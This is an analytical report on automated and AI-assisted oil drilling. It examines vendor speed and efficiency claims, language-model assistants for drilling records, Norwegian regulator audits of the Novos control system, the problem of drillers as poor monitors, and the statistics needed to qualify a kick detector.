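A drilling plan is a weak comparison because any system looks fast against a cautious plan. Past wells are a better comparison, but they can differ from the new well in several ways at once. In the Middle East case, the earlier wells had been slow because of long decision cycles, and the new well also had a more advanced tool for mapping the rock. The mapping tool, the faster decisions and the automatic steering may each have contributed to the four days.

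SLB's 21 steering runs have a larger comparison group, which the company restricted to similar tools and the same early part of the curve. Manual runs needed an average of 4.8 commands, and the 21 runs needed 33% fewer, or about 3.2. This is good evidence that the tool needs less attention from the surface. The comparison did not count collisions with other wells or stuck drill strings, so it doesn't show whether the tool reduces them.

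The 12-well campaign comes closest to a controlled trial. After software had drilled the first two wells with 85% autonomy, SLB challenged its staff to beat it, and they could not. Automated drilling's speed gains of 48% over manual drilling and 25% over advisory mode imply that advisory mode was about 18% faster than manual drilling (1.48 ÷ 1.25), so some of the gain did not require automatic control. JPT does not report how many sections used each mode or whether SLB chose the order at random. If the manual sections were in harder rock, the comparison would overstate the benefit of automation.

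None of these results comes from an independent validation. The data needed for one probably exist, since rigs record both the commands and the response to them. An outside team could compare automated and manual sections in the same formations if the companies released data from the bad runs as well as the good ones.

### More than 120 rigs on one platform

The largest recent deployment is an AI-enabled monitoring platform that, according to an August 2026 announcement by Abu Dhabi's national oil company ADNOC and SLB, covers ADNOC's fleet of more than 120 rigs. It collects live rig data in one place, produces dashboards and reports, and flags possible problems. By the company's description it doesn't operate machinery, so it is an advisory system. *Walking Into the Future* (Offshore Engineer, 2026) describes a rig delivered to ADNOC Drilling as the company's first AI-enabled, fully automated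 island rig, but the delivery doesn't show how well the rig performs.

According to MarineLink's *ADNOC, SLB Deploy AI Platform to Manage Drilling Operations* (2026), the platform cuts engineering effort by 30 to 40% and lets engineers support two to three times more rigs "while maintaining effective oversight". The article gives no baseline for either figure and no measure of oversight.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. If each rig takes 30 to 40% less work, an engineer can support about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rigs. Supporting two to three times as many would require 50 to 67% less work per rig. The 30 to 40% figure may also cover other kinds of work, or engineers may now give each rig less attention than the saving in work justifies.

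An engineer's attention matters most when two rigs have trouble at once. If each rig needs an engineer's full attention 5% of the time, and problems on different rigs are independent, an engineer with three rigs faces two or more simultaneous problems for about 5 minutes in a 12-hour shift. With nine rigs, the overlap lasts about 51 minutes, roughly ten times as long. Software could offset this by making each problem quicker to resolve, but a company would have to measure whether it does.

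MarineLink also reports that the platform helps cut incident response times by 4 to 12 hours. The claim cannot concern kicks, which need a response within minutes and which the rig crew still has to notice and act on. It may well be true of slower problems, such as gradual wear or poor hole cleaning.

Attention is also divided in steering, where Chmela and colleagues describe one directional driller working remotely on several wells at the same time. Ryan Carroll of SLB told the August panel that staff increasingly decide how aggressive or cautious the software should be, instead of making each decision themselves. A poor setting could then affect every well that uses it, rather than the single well affected by a driller's bad decision.

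### Assistants that search and write

A language model generates text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in its training text. On its own, it cannot reliably answer questions about particular wells, so developers connect it to a company's records. In the simplest design, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the user's question. In a more complex design, called an agent, the model selects a tool, such as a database query, receives the result and repeats the process until it has enough information to write an answer.

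*TADI* is an agent of this kind for the Volve field. It answers questions using measurements and 1,759 daily drilling reports, with 12 tools and up to ten steps per question. The study's 95 automated tests check that the code reads files, converts units and runs its tools correctly. The study also includes three worked cases and a set of 130 questions, but experts have not yet scored the answers.

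One of the worked cases seems to contain a mistake. When the system was asked for a well's drilling phases, its phase-detection tool put the start of the 8½-inch section at 2,907 m. But according to the daily report the system quoted as evidence, the crew lowered the 8½-inch assembly to the bottom at 2,577 m and then drilled to 2,907 m. The section therefore seems to start 330 m higher, and the tool may have used the depth at the end of the day. The tool is ordinary code, so a stronger language model would help only if it detected the conflict between the tool's output and the report.

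The study proposes a score for how well an answer is grounded in evidence:

score = ⅓ × (1 if it has a measurement + 1 if it has a dated quotation + share of the six required headings present).

The answer about the drilling phases had all of these and would get the maximum score of 1. The score measures whether evidence is present, not whether the conclusion agrees with it, and the study says the score cannot replace human judgment.

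The study also concludes that specialised tools matter more than model size. That may be right, but the author only predicted how simpler systems would compare and did not test them. One known weakness that matters for safety statistics is that the software can confuse "kick off" (starting to steer a well away from vertical) with a kick.

Software that uses a language model to help prepare daily drilling reports has been tested on working rigs. It assigns standard activity codes to each part of the report, according to the programme for a March 2026 forum by the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC, 2026). The software finds similar entries that people coded in the past, and the language model chooses a code and gives a reason. On four rigs, over more than 150 rig-days, it cut report preparation time by more than half. The programme prints this description under another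 speaker's talk, but it matches software from the company Kwantis.

The trial measured time saved. According to the programme, the reports still complied with IADC's standard, but it doesn't give the share of codes that were correct. Wrong codes would also affect stuck-pipe models, which get their labels from these reports. A system that copies old codes will repeat the crews' errors more consistently than the crews did. A simple check would be to have two engineers code a sample of days without seeing the software's choice.

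At the same forum, the drilling contractor Nabors reported using generative AI to prepare plans for seven wells. Extracting the information took about 2 minutes instead of 1.5 to 2 hours, with an accuracy of about 95%. Engineers checked the output against manual plans and sometimes found the output more accurate. The 2 minutes do not appear to include this checking. At 95% accuracy, about five values in a plan of 100 would be wrong, and an incorrect casing depth is far more serious than an incorrect bit name.

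SLB's *Transforming drilling data management with DrillOps™ reporting* describes software that can fill in up to 95% of a daily report. This figure measures how complete the form is, so it can't be compared with Nabors' 95%.

### Assistants that recommend

Newer products also suggest actions. *Generative and agentic AI solutions unlock new insights for drilling* (Whitfield, 2026) describes SLB's assistant Tela, which can analyse live data, plan a series of steps and predict drilling problems. DeepIQ, another vendor, links a company's records in a network of wells, equipment and events. An engineer can then ask for similar wells and receive a summary of their hazards and what worked.

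DeepIQ says its software reports when the records contain no support for an answer, instead of guessing. This could easily be tested by asking questions whose answers are known to be missing. Whitfield's article gives no results from such a test and no error rate for any of the products. The vendors are fairly open about the risk of errors. DeepIQ's founder warns that an impressive answer can be very inaccurate without expert knowledge behind it, and Kwantis's head of AI says users have to expect the models to behave unexpectedly sometimes. Both Kwantis and SLB present their assistants as support for engineers, who remain responsible for the decision.

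An engineer can check a recommendation only if they know where it came from. Quoting the report helps, as in *TADI*, but the 330 m discrepancy is easy to miss even with the quotation in view. An engineer who reads twenty plausible answers a day will probably check fewer of them over time.

### Consistency and distance from danger

The industry argues that automation makes drilling more consistent as well as faster. Performance varies between crews, and between the start and end of a crew's shift. Akkaoui argues that automation reduces this variation and spreads the skill of the best people across many rigs. Chmela and colleagues say that some directional drillers steer very well while others fail to allow for all the variables. The reduction in surface commands and the enforcement of pressure limits on every connection fit this argument. The drawback is that an automated system also repeats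 its mistakes.

Robots offer a more direct benefit, because heavy pipe and rotating machinery injure people on the rig floor. Drilling Contractor (2025) describes NOV's robotic arms, launched in 2022, which handle pipe while workers move to jobs farther from these hazards. The contractor H&P uses a similar system in the Midland basin in Texas. Todd Fox of H&P writes that it connects pipe without manual handling and performs as well as the company's crews.

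Moving workers off the rig floor plausibly improves safety, because pipe there can no longer strike them. An industry specialist told JPT that modern systems are safer than manual work, but none of these accounts includes injury figures. Robots also need repair, often in the same confined area. A smaller crew has fewer injuries in total even if the risk per hour stays the same, so a fair comparison would count injuries per hour worked and include maintenance staff.

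Large companies could make that comparison. If a conventional rig has one recordable injury every two years, detecting a halving of that rate with robots would take about 94 rig-years in each group, under the same statistical assumptions as the stuck-pipe trial described earlier. A company with 120 rigs, half of them with robots, would have the data in about 19 months. Showing an effect on blowouts would take far longer because they are much rarer.

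### Installed and ready are different things

Crews tend to give software more control as they get used to it. JPT reports that on a gas project off Argentina, growing confidence in the system's recommendations allows a crew to move more of the work from advisory mode to automatic control. Weeks of normal drilling are a reasonable basis for trusting the system in normal drilling, but they are little evidence of how it would perform during a sensor failure or a kick if the crew has not yet faced one with the system running.

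Long use across many wells is better evidence, though weaker than it sounds. JPT's *Halliburton Acquires Sekal To Expand Drilling Automation Portfolio* (April 2026) reports that Sekal's products have helped drill more than 1,300 wells. The total does not separate wells where software controlled the machinery from those where it only advised. Even if the software had controlled the machinery in all 1,300 wells and caused no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 430 wells at 95% confidence. The software versions also changed over the years. A record of every override, safe-mode event and wrong limit would be more informative than the number of wells.

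Technology qualification is supposed to supply such evidence before a system spreads, but in Norway the automated drilling control system Novos spread first. The offshore safety regulator, Havtil, had repeatedly asked Equinor to clarify its qualification criteria before it learned that Novos was already installed, in use or planned on several mobile rigs working for the company.

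## What Norwegian audits found about automated drilling

NOV's Novos system links a rig's automated functions and lets the driller run them from a screen. It works with programs from other suppliers, such as Sekal's DrillTronics. The Norwegian regulator's audits cover tests of such systems and also the drillers' experience with them, which the companies' own reports leave out. The regulator was called the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (PSA) until 2024, when it became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil).

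### The audit of the Askepott rig

In March and April 2022, a four-person PSA team examined automated drilling on Askepott, a jack-up rig operated by the contractor KCA Deutag for Equinor at the Oseberg field in the North Sea. PSA's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) draws on 14 interviews with people on board, at the associated operation centres and in the safety service. The team also reviewed documents, watched demonstrations and inspected the systems on the rig.

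The companies expected the driller to monitor the automation and step in when needed. PSA found that in several cases the system did not present information in a way that let the driller do this effectively. PSA identified seven breaches of the regulations. One was Equinor's and concerned technology qualification. The other six were KCA Deutag's and concerned the display, alarms, risk assessment, the handling of known faults, procedures and training (PSA, 2022).

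### A rollout ahead of its own evidence

Norwegian rules require companies to qualify new technology before they use it. Equinor first treated Novos as an upgrade and began qualifying it two months after signing the purchase contract. Qualification included a factory acceptance test, a design verification by the assurance company DNV, and hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real controller runs against simulated machinery.

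PSA found that these tests mainly covered system integrity, technical functions and the connections between systems. Equinor had no criteria for operational or human factors and could say only that users had taken part. A factory test that confirms a command to slow the hoist reaches the hoist doesn't show whether a busy driller would notice if the command was wrong.

Equinor's plan to use Novos widely after completing a first use was reasonable. But the company based "first use" on a June 2019 factory test for the Johan Sverdrup field and the availability of manuals and installation procedures. Nobody installed, tested or used Novos at Johan Sverdrup before Equinor extended it to other facilities. Equinor was also supposed to evaluate Novos after its use on the first three mobile rigs in 2019, but did not.

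Equinor required Novos in its 2018 contracts with Odfjell and Transocean, before the factory test had taken place. It did the same with Valaris in 2019 and Maersk in 2020.

At least eight facilities had adopted the system by the time of the audit, according to PSA. Havtil (2025) later named only five where it was in use in 2022: Askepott, Askeladden, Deepsea Atlantic, Deepsea Aberdeen and Johan Sverdrup. The regulator doesn't explain the difference, though the higher figure may include rigs where the software was installed but not used. On either count, Equinor missed a good opportunity to evaluate the system on three working rigs before the same design reached the others. Such an evaluation could have shown how often drillers overrode the system and why.

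### Two interfaces and a backlog of alarms

On Askepott, Novos ran alongside Cyberbase, the rig's existing control system, and the two had no common interface. Drillers had to enter related settings in both. The systems used different colours and layouts and showed the same information, such as weight on bit and drilling speed, differently. When an automated operation stopped, the driller had to work out which system held the relevant setting.

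Users told PSA that Novos produced error messages or took unexpected actions that they found hard to understand. They could not always find out why it had stopped or predict what a corrective command would do. Returning to automatic mode after a failure was difficult in several operating modes.

The alarms had similar problems. PSA's inspectors saw many alarms in Novos that had been active for a long time but that no one had acknowledged. Other suppliers' programs could run inside Novos but had no access to its alarm system, so if one of them had a safety-related fault, the driller depended on a phone call from the onshore operation centre to learn of it. If a company installed a kick detector this way, the call would take up part of the few minutes of warning that the detector was meant to provide.

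KCA Deutag checked the alarm load once a year, using a sample from one week. Its standard did not require the rig to be drilling at the time, so the sample could come from a quiet period. Even so, the number of standing alarms exceeded the company's own limit. The analysis left out some of the systems in the cabin and did not compare peak alarm rates with the limit for them. The company had taken no steps to reduce the number of alarms since the rig entered service.

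### Losing the "feel" for the well

Novos was meant to give drillers a better understanding of the well, but those on Askepott felt that it distanced them from what was happening downhole. Some described losing their "feel", or finding it hard to "remember" the well when they were mostly monitoring. These impressions come from a small number of interviews, and PSA did not test whether the drillers knew less about the well. They still matter because a driller who takes over in an emergency needs to know what the well has been doing for the past few hours.

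Drillers switched to manual control when they doubted the system or when the automation was too slow to meet their performance targets, so the rig changed mode often. Crew members had limited awareness of the risks of changing mode, which the risk assessments did not cover.

The targets mostly concerned speed and efficiency. Some measured single operations to two decimal places, and staff reviewed progress at a meeting every morning. Some managers understood better than others that this could put crews under time pressure.

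Frequent switching could also bias companies' claims about speed. If crews turn the automation off when drilling becomes difficult, the automated stretches will tend to be the easy ones, and automated drilling would look faster than manual drilling even if the software made no difference. To avoid this, an analyst would have to classify each stretch by the mode in which the crew began it, even if they later switched.

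### Warnings that nobody followed up

Some of these problems were known in 2019, three years before the audit, when DNV's design verification identified faults in the Novos interface. The contractor, KCA Deutag, recorded the faults but soon closed the case without changing anything. It relied on NOV's assurance that future upgrades would fix them and on an NOV analysis that it could not access. PSA checked the upgrades that followed and found largely minor graphics adjustments.

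DNV also based its verification partly on the assumption that someone had assessed the risks of operating Novos, including its work procedures and its interaction with safety systems. PSA found no such systematic assessment. The 2019 hazard and operability study (Hazop), a structured search for ways a system can go wrong, was supposed to identify new hazards from combining Novos with Cyberbase, but its main recommendation was that the companies work closely together to clarify roles and phase the system in efficiently.

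The study produced a list of measures and identified the drillers' workload as a risk that could lead to human error. KCA Deutag cancelled the measure calling for a human factors analysis, which would have examined the drillers' tasks, displays and workload. It also cancelled a measure on switching from automatic to manual mode, which crews later relied on whenever they were unsure. It closed a third measure, on workload, partly by referring to an analysis planned for late 2022. The company had no guidance on how long a driller should stay in the chair.

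Training did not make up for the design problems. The courses took place before the software was finished, and later updates changed how it worked. Crew members who joined after installation got little planned practice, such as simulator sessions. The written instructions were mostly checklists for setting up Novos and did not explain what the driller should watch once it was running. Crews relied on remote support from trainers to set up the system, and long periods could pass between operations that used it.

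### Two orders to Equinor

In June 2022, PSA's *Order after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) gave Equinor until 1 May 2023 to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using Novos, and to show through qualification that the system could meet the requirements. Equinor also had to put compensating measures in place by 1 October 2022 to keep operations safe until qualification was complete.

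Havtil and Equinor met three times in 2023, and Havtil also asked Equinor to explain how its criteria represented real conditions. At another meeting on 12 September 2025, more than two years after the deadline, Equinor confirmed that its use of Novos was spreading. When Havtil asked for the system's technology readiness level (TRL), Equinor replied that it had chosen to keep Novos at TRL-4, "ready for first use", and that the qualification had not changed since the 2022 audit.

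Havtil does not name the scale behind TRL-4, but the description "ready for first use" doesn't fit a system that several rigs were already using. A low rating does not prove that Novos is unsafe. Equinor may have kept it low because the qualification was unfinished, in which case the rating was honest. But expanding the system's use was inconsistent with rating it as untried.

On 19 December 2025, Havtil called the expansion a serious breach of the regulations and issued a new order. Equinor must show through qualification that Novos can meet the requirements before any further facility working for the company starts using it. The order does not require Equinor to turn the system off on rigs that already have it. The company had three weeks to appeal to the Ministry of Energy, according to Havtil's letter.

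The new deadline was 1 June 2026, but as of August 2026 Havtil's page on the order did not show whether Equinor had met it. Equinor does not appear to have published a response to the order, so its position is known only from Havtil's account of the September meeting. Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026) covers both the order and Equinor's claims about the benefits of AI, but includes no reply from the company.

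### Vår Energi and the argument from experience

A week before issuing that order, Havtil audited another Norwegian operator, Vår Energi, from 10 to 12 December 2025. Havtil based its report on presentations, documents and three interviews with senior staff. Vår Energi regarded Novos and DrillTronics as proven because the industry had used them since 2017. The company relied on the suppliers' assessments and on positive experience elsewhere, and concluded that it did not need to qualify either system.

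Relying on other users' experience is weak reasoning when they have not properly assessed the system either. Equinor was using Novos on several rigs, but the system's qualification had not changed since 2022. If Vår Energi counted those rigs as positive experience, it was treating the system's wider use as evidence of proper testing. The suppliers may have had better evidence from other users, but Vår Energi had not done its own assessment when it installed the two systems.

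Vår Energi did recognise that three other technologies needed qualification: Halliburton's LOGIX steering software, wired drill pipe and a program called AutoROP. It had no process for qualifying them, so it used its general procedure for managing changes. The acceptance criteria that Havtil saw were broad goals. The company also could not explain how it would qualify the technologies as a combined system, beyond commissioning and an acceptance test. Its risk assessments did not clearly address major accidents.

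Havtil found three breaches, in qualification, analysis and the handling of known faults. On 5 February 2026, it ordered Vår Energi to prepare criteria and complete the qualification before using the systems, and to submit a binding plan within two weeks (Havtil, 2026). The regulator also acknowledged that automation can reduce risk, for example by making operations more consistent and analysing more information faster.

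### How far the audits can be generalised

An October 2021 audit of the rig Transocean Enabler found six breaches. Havtil's summary lists several weaknesses that PSA also found on Askepott five months later.

| Audit | Companies | Breaches | Technology qualification | Risk or workplace analysis | Alarms | Competence or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transocean Enabler, 2021 | Equinor, Transocean | 6 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
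| Askepott, 2022 | Equinor, KCA Deutag | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vår Energi, 2025 | Vår Energi | 3 | Yes | Yes | – | – |

A dash means that the audit reported no breach under that heading, possibly because the inspectors did not examine the topic closely. All three audits reported inadequate analysis. They cover two operators and two drilling contractors, so the problem was not confined to one crew.

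Three audits in one country are a small sample, and the companies inspected may not be typical because the regulator chooses its targets by risk. The auditors checked whether companies followed the rules and did not compare accident rates on rigs with and without Novos. The Askepott report describes no accident caused by the system. Norwegian rules also place unusual weight on human factors and on each company's own qualification work, so the same rig with the same risks might have had fewer breaches under another country's rules.

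Much of the audited software did not use machine learning. DrillTronics is physics-based, and Novos mainly connects other programs. The findings about displays, alarms and training also apply to machine-learning models, because the driller has to supervise them in the same cabin. But the audits provide no evidence on problems specific to machine learning, such as a kick detector becoming less accurate in a new field.

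### What the regulator found among AI developers

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), three Havtil specialists, address AI more directly. They draw on audits, meetings with developers and users, and commissioned studies since 2018. Bergh was also on the Askepott audit team, so their paper does not independently confirm that audit. They don't state how many projects they followed, so it is impossible to tell how common each problem is.

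The auditors met developers and managers who did not know the industry's major accident risks or the requirement to qualify new technology. Projects involved future users to some extent, but sometimes late, or mainly to discuss normal operations rather than failures. They seldom involved human factors experts and often left out safety delegates, whom workers elect to represent them on safety. The head of one large operating company had said in an interview that the biggest risk with AI was not using it.

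Companies also tended to assess each digital system on its own, with a single user in mind, although a driller's cabin contains several people and many systems. On Askepott, for instance, separate assessments covered Novos in 2019, wired drill pipe in 2020 and DrillTronics in 2022. The wired pipe assessment treated a failure largely as a loss of communication and did not cover what would happen if the onshore centre kept advising the driller using bad data.

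Sometimes nobody had settled who would maintain a product after it was sold, and suppliers did not always tell buyers when they changed or updated it. A company that isn't told about a change can't know whether its earlier tests still apply to the version it is running.

Lootz and colleagues also met developers who understood major hazards well and were keen to qualify their products before use. Some strongly opposed high-risk uses of language models that search company records, because the models could distort safety information by inventing a detail or slightly changing the wording. Other developers thought highly of the same tools. In 2023, PSA reported that operating companies had improved their analyses of working conditions in control rooms following its alarm audits.

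Researchers outside the regulator have reached similar conclusions. In *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, Johnsen and Aminoff (2024) used literature reviews, case studies and interviews with experts on oil and gas and on autonomous ships. They found shortcomings in early user involvement and in design for human thinking and perception. They recommend a scale that rates how ready a technology is for people to use safely, which a technology readiness level may not show.

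Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* says the regulator wrote to the industry in May 2025, confirming that the existing requirements for managing risks and barriers also cover AI.

### Why people are poor monitors

Many of the developers and managers told Havtil their systems would be safe because a person would always be there to intervene, but research on automation gives good reasons to doubt this.

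Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Slides on a meta-analysis, published by the National Academies, describe how automation weakens the first two. As people hand more of a task to automation, they look at the process less and may not notice a failure. They may also follow the software's advice without checking the data behind it. If they notice a failure, they may not understand what the automation was doing and may therefore intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

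This is partly because monitoring a task is different from doing it. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes the "substitution myth", the assumption that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. A driller who controls the hoist by hand constantly learns about the well from how it responds to each adjustment, while one who watches a screen has to look for that information deliberately, during hours when nothing seems to need attention.

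More reliable software can make the problem worse, because people have less reason to watch it and less practice in taking over. Suppose that a dangerous error occurs once every 1,000 hours in manual drilling and that the crew catches 95% of these errors in time, so one gets through every 20,000 hours. Now suppose that automation makes a dangerous error only once every 5,000 hours, but the crew, now less attentive, catches only 70% of them. One then gets through about every 16,700 hours, which is slightly worse than before. With these invented figures, the crew would have to catch at least 75% of the software's errors for automation to be as safe as manual drilling.

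In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that warnings about automation from 40 years earlier still apply, and that AI brings new problems because it is hard to understand and its limitations are hidden. Lootz and colleagues note that deep neural networks may give better predictions while making it harder for the person supervising them to recognise a bad one.

Much of the research comes from aviation and other settings outside drilling, so the size of the effect on a rig is unknown. The Askepott drillers' accounts are consistent with the effect, but a company could measure it directly in a simulator. The company could introduce a fault after two hours of uneventful automated drilling and compare the drillers' response times with those of crews who had been drilling manually.

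### No reported AI incidents

Lootz and colleagues write that no AI incidents had been reported to Havtil by 2025 and that they had seen no systematic reporting within companies. They also knew of no investigation of an AI incident in the petroleum industry in any country. Slides that Bergh presented to offshore regulators in September 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, likewise list no petroleum-related AI incident as investigated. Havtil's February 2026 order to Vår Energi concerns missing qualification and mentions no incident.

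These statements are weak evidence of safety because the industry had no criteria for reporting an AI incident. If a model missed the early signs of a kick and the driller closed the well in time, the crew would probably report the kick but might not record that the software had failed to give a warning. Even if 20 incidents occurred and each had a 5% chance of being recognised and reported as AI-related, there would still be a 36% chance of no reports (0.95²⁰).

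Companies record some of the information needed for useful statistics on AI incidents. The documents that PSA used for the Askepott audit include a log of equipment faults and a case about a lost signal from the wired drill pipe. The statistics would also require a shared definition of an AI incident and a record of the software version in use and the hours it had run. The US reporting scheme for blowout preventer faults shows that this is possible.

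Norway's general safety statistics don't provide the missing safety evidence either. Lootz and colleagues report that the country's indicators of major accident risk improved over a long period up to 2023, and they credit much of the improvement to learning from incidents. The improvement began well before companies introduced these systems, and the indicators do not separate wells drilled with AI from the others.

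In October 2025, Havtil held a workshop with operators and suppliers on using AI to learn from past incidents of all kinds. Participants wanted a common way to classify causes, which could also make failures involving software easier to identify. But according to Havtil, legal, competitive and security concerns made many companies reluctant to share detailed incident data, and the workshop ended without specific plans for further work.

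## What a safety argument for a drilling model must show

There are no AI incidents on record to learn from, so a company has to show that a model is safe enough before crews rely on it. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use matters because a kick detector that is safe as an additional check could be dangerous as the only alarm.

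### Qualifying a new technology

Equinor and Vår Energi both fell short of section 9 of Norway's Facilities Regulations. That section, published by Havtil as *§ 9 Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*, requires companies to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using new technology. The criteria must represent the relevant conditions of use, and the tests must demonstrate that the technology can meet the requirements. Under the section's guideline, "known products used in a new way" also count as new, so ten years of use on land would not exempt a detector from qualification on a floating rig.

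The guideline recommends DNV-RP-A203, a qualification procedure published by DNV, which also verified the Novos design. The following example uses invented figures to show how an advisory kick detector could be qualified.

1. **State the use.** The detector advises drillers on jack-up rigs, which stand on the seabed, while they drill or add pipe with water-based mud. It does not cover moving the string in or out of the well.
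2. **Set the requirements.** At an inflow of 100 litres a minute, the alarm must sound before 0.5 m³ has entered the well. The detector may raise no more than one false alarm a week.
3. **List the failure modes.** A flow meter may drift, data may arrive late, the model may mistake a kick for ballooning, or a driller may mute the alarm.
4. **Test under representative conditions.** In its May 2025 letter to the industry, Havtil wrote that test criteria must cover failures and accident situations as well as normal operation, and must include how people and the software work together.
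5. **Compare the results with the acceptance criteria.** The team fixes these before testing. If the detector raises two false alarms a week, it fails.
6. **Monitor it after release.** The company checks that the rig, the wells and the software still match what it tested.

Havtil commissioned DNV to review how companies should manage AI risk. The resulting report, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), explains why DNV's own procedure, DNV-RP-A203, is not enough by itself. It was designed mainly for physical components and gives limited guidance on software. AI may also change the work around it, so a company may need new barriers as well as a working model. DNV sells assurance services and has its own recommended practice for AI, so it benefits if companies accept that they need more guidance. But DNV is criticizing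 its own procedure, which makes the criticism more believable.

Software is harder to test than hardware. If a valve closes 10,000 times in a test, its next closure will be much like the others, but software can receive too many combinations and sequences of readings for anyone to test them all. Markussen and colleagues conclude that passing every test is not sufficient evidence that software is safe, and that years of trouble-free use do not rule out a dangerous failure.

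### Safety integrity levels and learned models

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when pressure gets too high. It grades the functions these systems perform by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A SIL 1 function that acts only on demand may fail between one in 100 and one in 10 of the times it is needed. Each higher level allows a tenth as many failures as the level below it.

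These probabilities cover random hardware faults. There is no agreed way to calculate the probability of a software fault, so the standard prescribes strict methods for specifying, writing and checking the code. Engineers then treat the remaining software risk as negligible. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification is open to criticism.

Learned models fit this approach poorly. In a conventional shutdown program, a reviewer can trace each instruction to a requirement, such as closing a valve when pressure exceeds 300 bar. Reviewers can't trace a neural network's weights to individual requirements in this way, and only the training examples specify part of what the network is supposed to do. Retraining can change all the weights, so the company has to repeat its tests.

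The DNV report also warns that some AI systems give different answers to the same input, which makes it hard to check whether an update has broken anything. This is a problem for language models and for systems that keep learning during use, but not for most kick classifiers, which give the same output for the same input once trained.

Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI in petroleum safety functions in the near future, because the logic of those functions is simple and the added complexity would be hard to justify. The software that normally runs the process faces looser requirements, because the industry relies on separate barriers to catch its errors. But a company can then claim only limited reliability for that software. The standards require the company to assume that the software will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once every ten years. They also recommend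 assuming that a barrier activated by a person reduces risk by a factor of ten at most.

Suppose a company will accept a certain accident no more than once in 10,000 years per rig. Even if the control software has a dangerous fault only once in ten years, and the driller catches nine out of ten, one gets through every 100 years. The remaining hundredfold reduction has to come from something else, such as an independent automatic shutdown at SIL 2.

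### How many kicks a test needs

Suppose a detector catches all of n independent kicks. If its true probability of missing a kick is p, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

| Miss probability to rule out | Kicks needed with no misses | Drilling time at one kick per 240 rig-days |
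|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 19 rig-years |
| 1% or more | About 300 | 197 rig-years |
| 0.1% or more | About 3,000 | 1,970 rig-years |

The last column uses the earlier figures of one kick per four wells and 60 days per well. A single miss raises the number of kicks needed for the 1% target from about 300 to 473. Detecting all 265 kicks counted in the Gulf of Mexico between 2011 and 2015 would still leave an upper bound of 1.1% on the miss rate. The Louisiana team's 19 scenarios without a miss give an upper bound of about 15%, assuming the scenarios were independent and representative of real kicks.

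Real kicks are often not independent, because those in one well share the same rock, sensors and crew. If 300 kicks came from 60 wells, five in each, and results within a well had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence as 300 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent kicks. The bound would then be 3%. A perfect record gives no way to estimate that correlation, because there are no misses to compare.

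The number of kicks needed also depends on the mix of operations. In Shell's deepwater data, a quarter of kicks occurred while crews were adding pipe. At that rate, a company would need about 1,200 kicks to get 300 of that type. It would also have to restart the count for each new software version unless it could show that the old results still applied.

False alarms are much easier to measure than missed kicks, because every uneventful day provides data. If a detector raises no false alarms in T days, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/T a day. A trial of 75 rig-days without a false alarm would therefore rule out a rate above one every 25 days, the limit in the earlier cost example for automatic closure. But the same trial would include only 0.3 kicks on average, so a field trial of a few months can't show that a detector rarely misses kicks.

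### Simulation, physical limits and independent barriers

A simulator can produce 3,000 kicks in a few days, including some too dangerous to create in a test well. A detector's miss rate on these kicks applies to real wells only if the simulated kicks, sensor faults and noise resemble real ones. Suppose the simulator represents 95% of real kicks well, and the detector misses 0.1% of those but half of the rest. The detector's true miss rate is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.6%, which is 26 times the simulated figure. Injecting gas into a few full-size wells helps to check the simulator, but those tests need to include the conditions where the simulator is most likely to be wrong.

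Physical limits restrict what a bad prediction can do. The pump-rate cap described earlier keeps the pressure below the fracture limit, and it would hold whatever rate a learned optimiser selected. For a kick detector, the equivalent is a fixed pit-volume alarm that the model cannot switch off. These limits work if a few measurable quantities describe the danger and the limits are set correctly. If the fracture pressure used to set the pump-rate cap is wrong, the cap will be wrong too.

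Independent barriers reduce the testing that each one needs. If two barriers each miss 10% of kicks independently, together they miss 1%. Showing that one barrier misses less than 10% takes 29 kicks, instead of the 300 needed to show that it misses less than 1%. But the company must also show that the barriers are independent. If two percentage points of each barrier's 10% come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty flow meter, the combined miss rate is about 2.7%.

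Markussen and colleagues note that a manual override is not independent if it runs on the same hardware as the AI. They also consider detecting danger the hardest part in many cases. A model may give no alarm in a situation it was never trained for, so somebody or something else has to notice the danger in time. They argue that understanding the process usually helps an operator do this more than understanding the algorithm does.

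### A short argument for an advisory kick detector

The claim for the jack-up detector might be that, during drilling and connections with water-based mud, it makes a kick less likely to exceed 1.5 m³ before the crew closes the well, and that the existing alarms work as before if the detector fails.

| Part | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Calibration records; tests with a drifting, delayed or disconnected flow meter | A meter that reads low without any warning |
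| Model | Held-out wells and injected gas; false alarms per day for each operation | Test kicks that are larger or faster than real ones; a threshold chosen on the test data |
| Driller response | Simulator sessions with unannounced kicks and a realistic number of false alarms | Drillers who mute the alarm, or wait for it when other signs already show a kick |
| Changing conditions | Checks that the inputs stay within the tested range; tests of each new version; a review of every real kick | A switch to oil-based mud, or an update that nobody tested |

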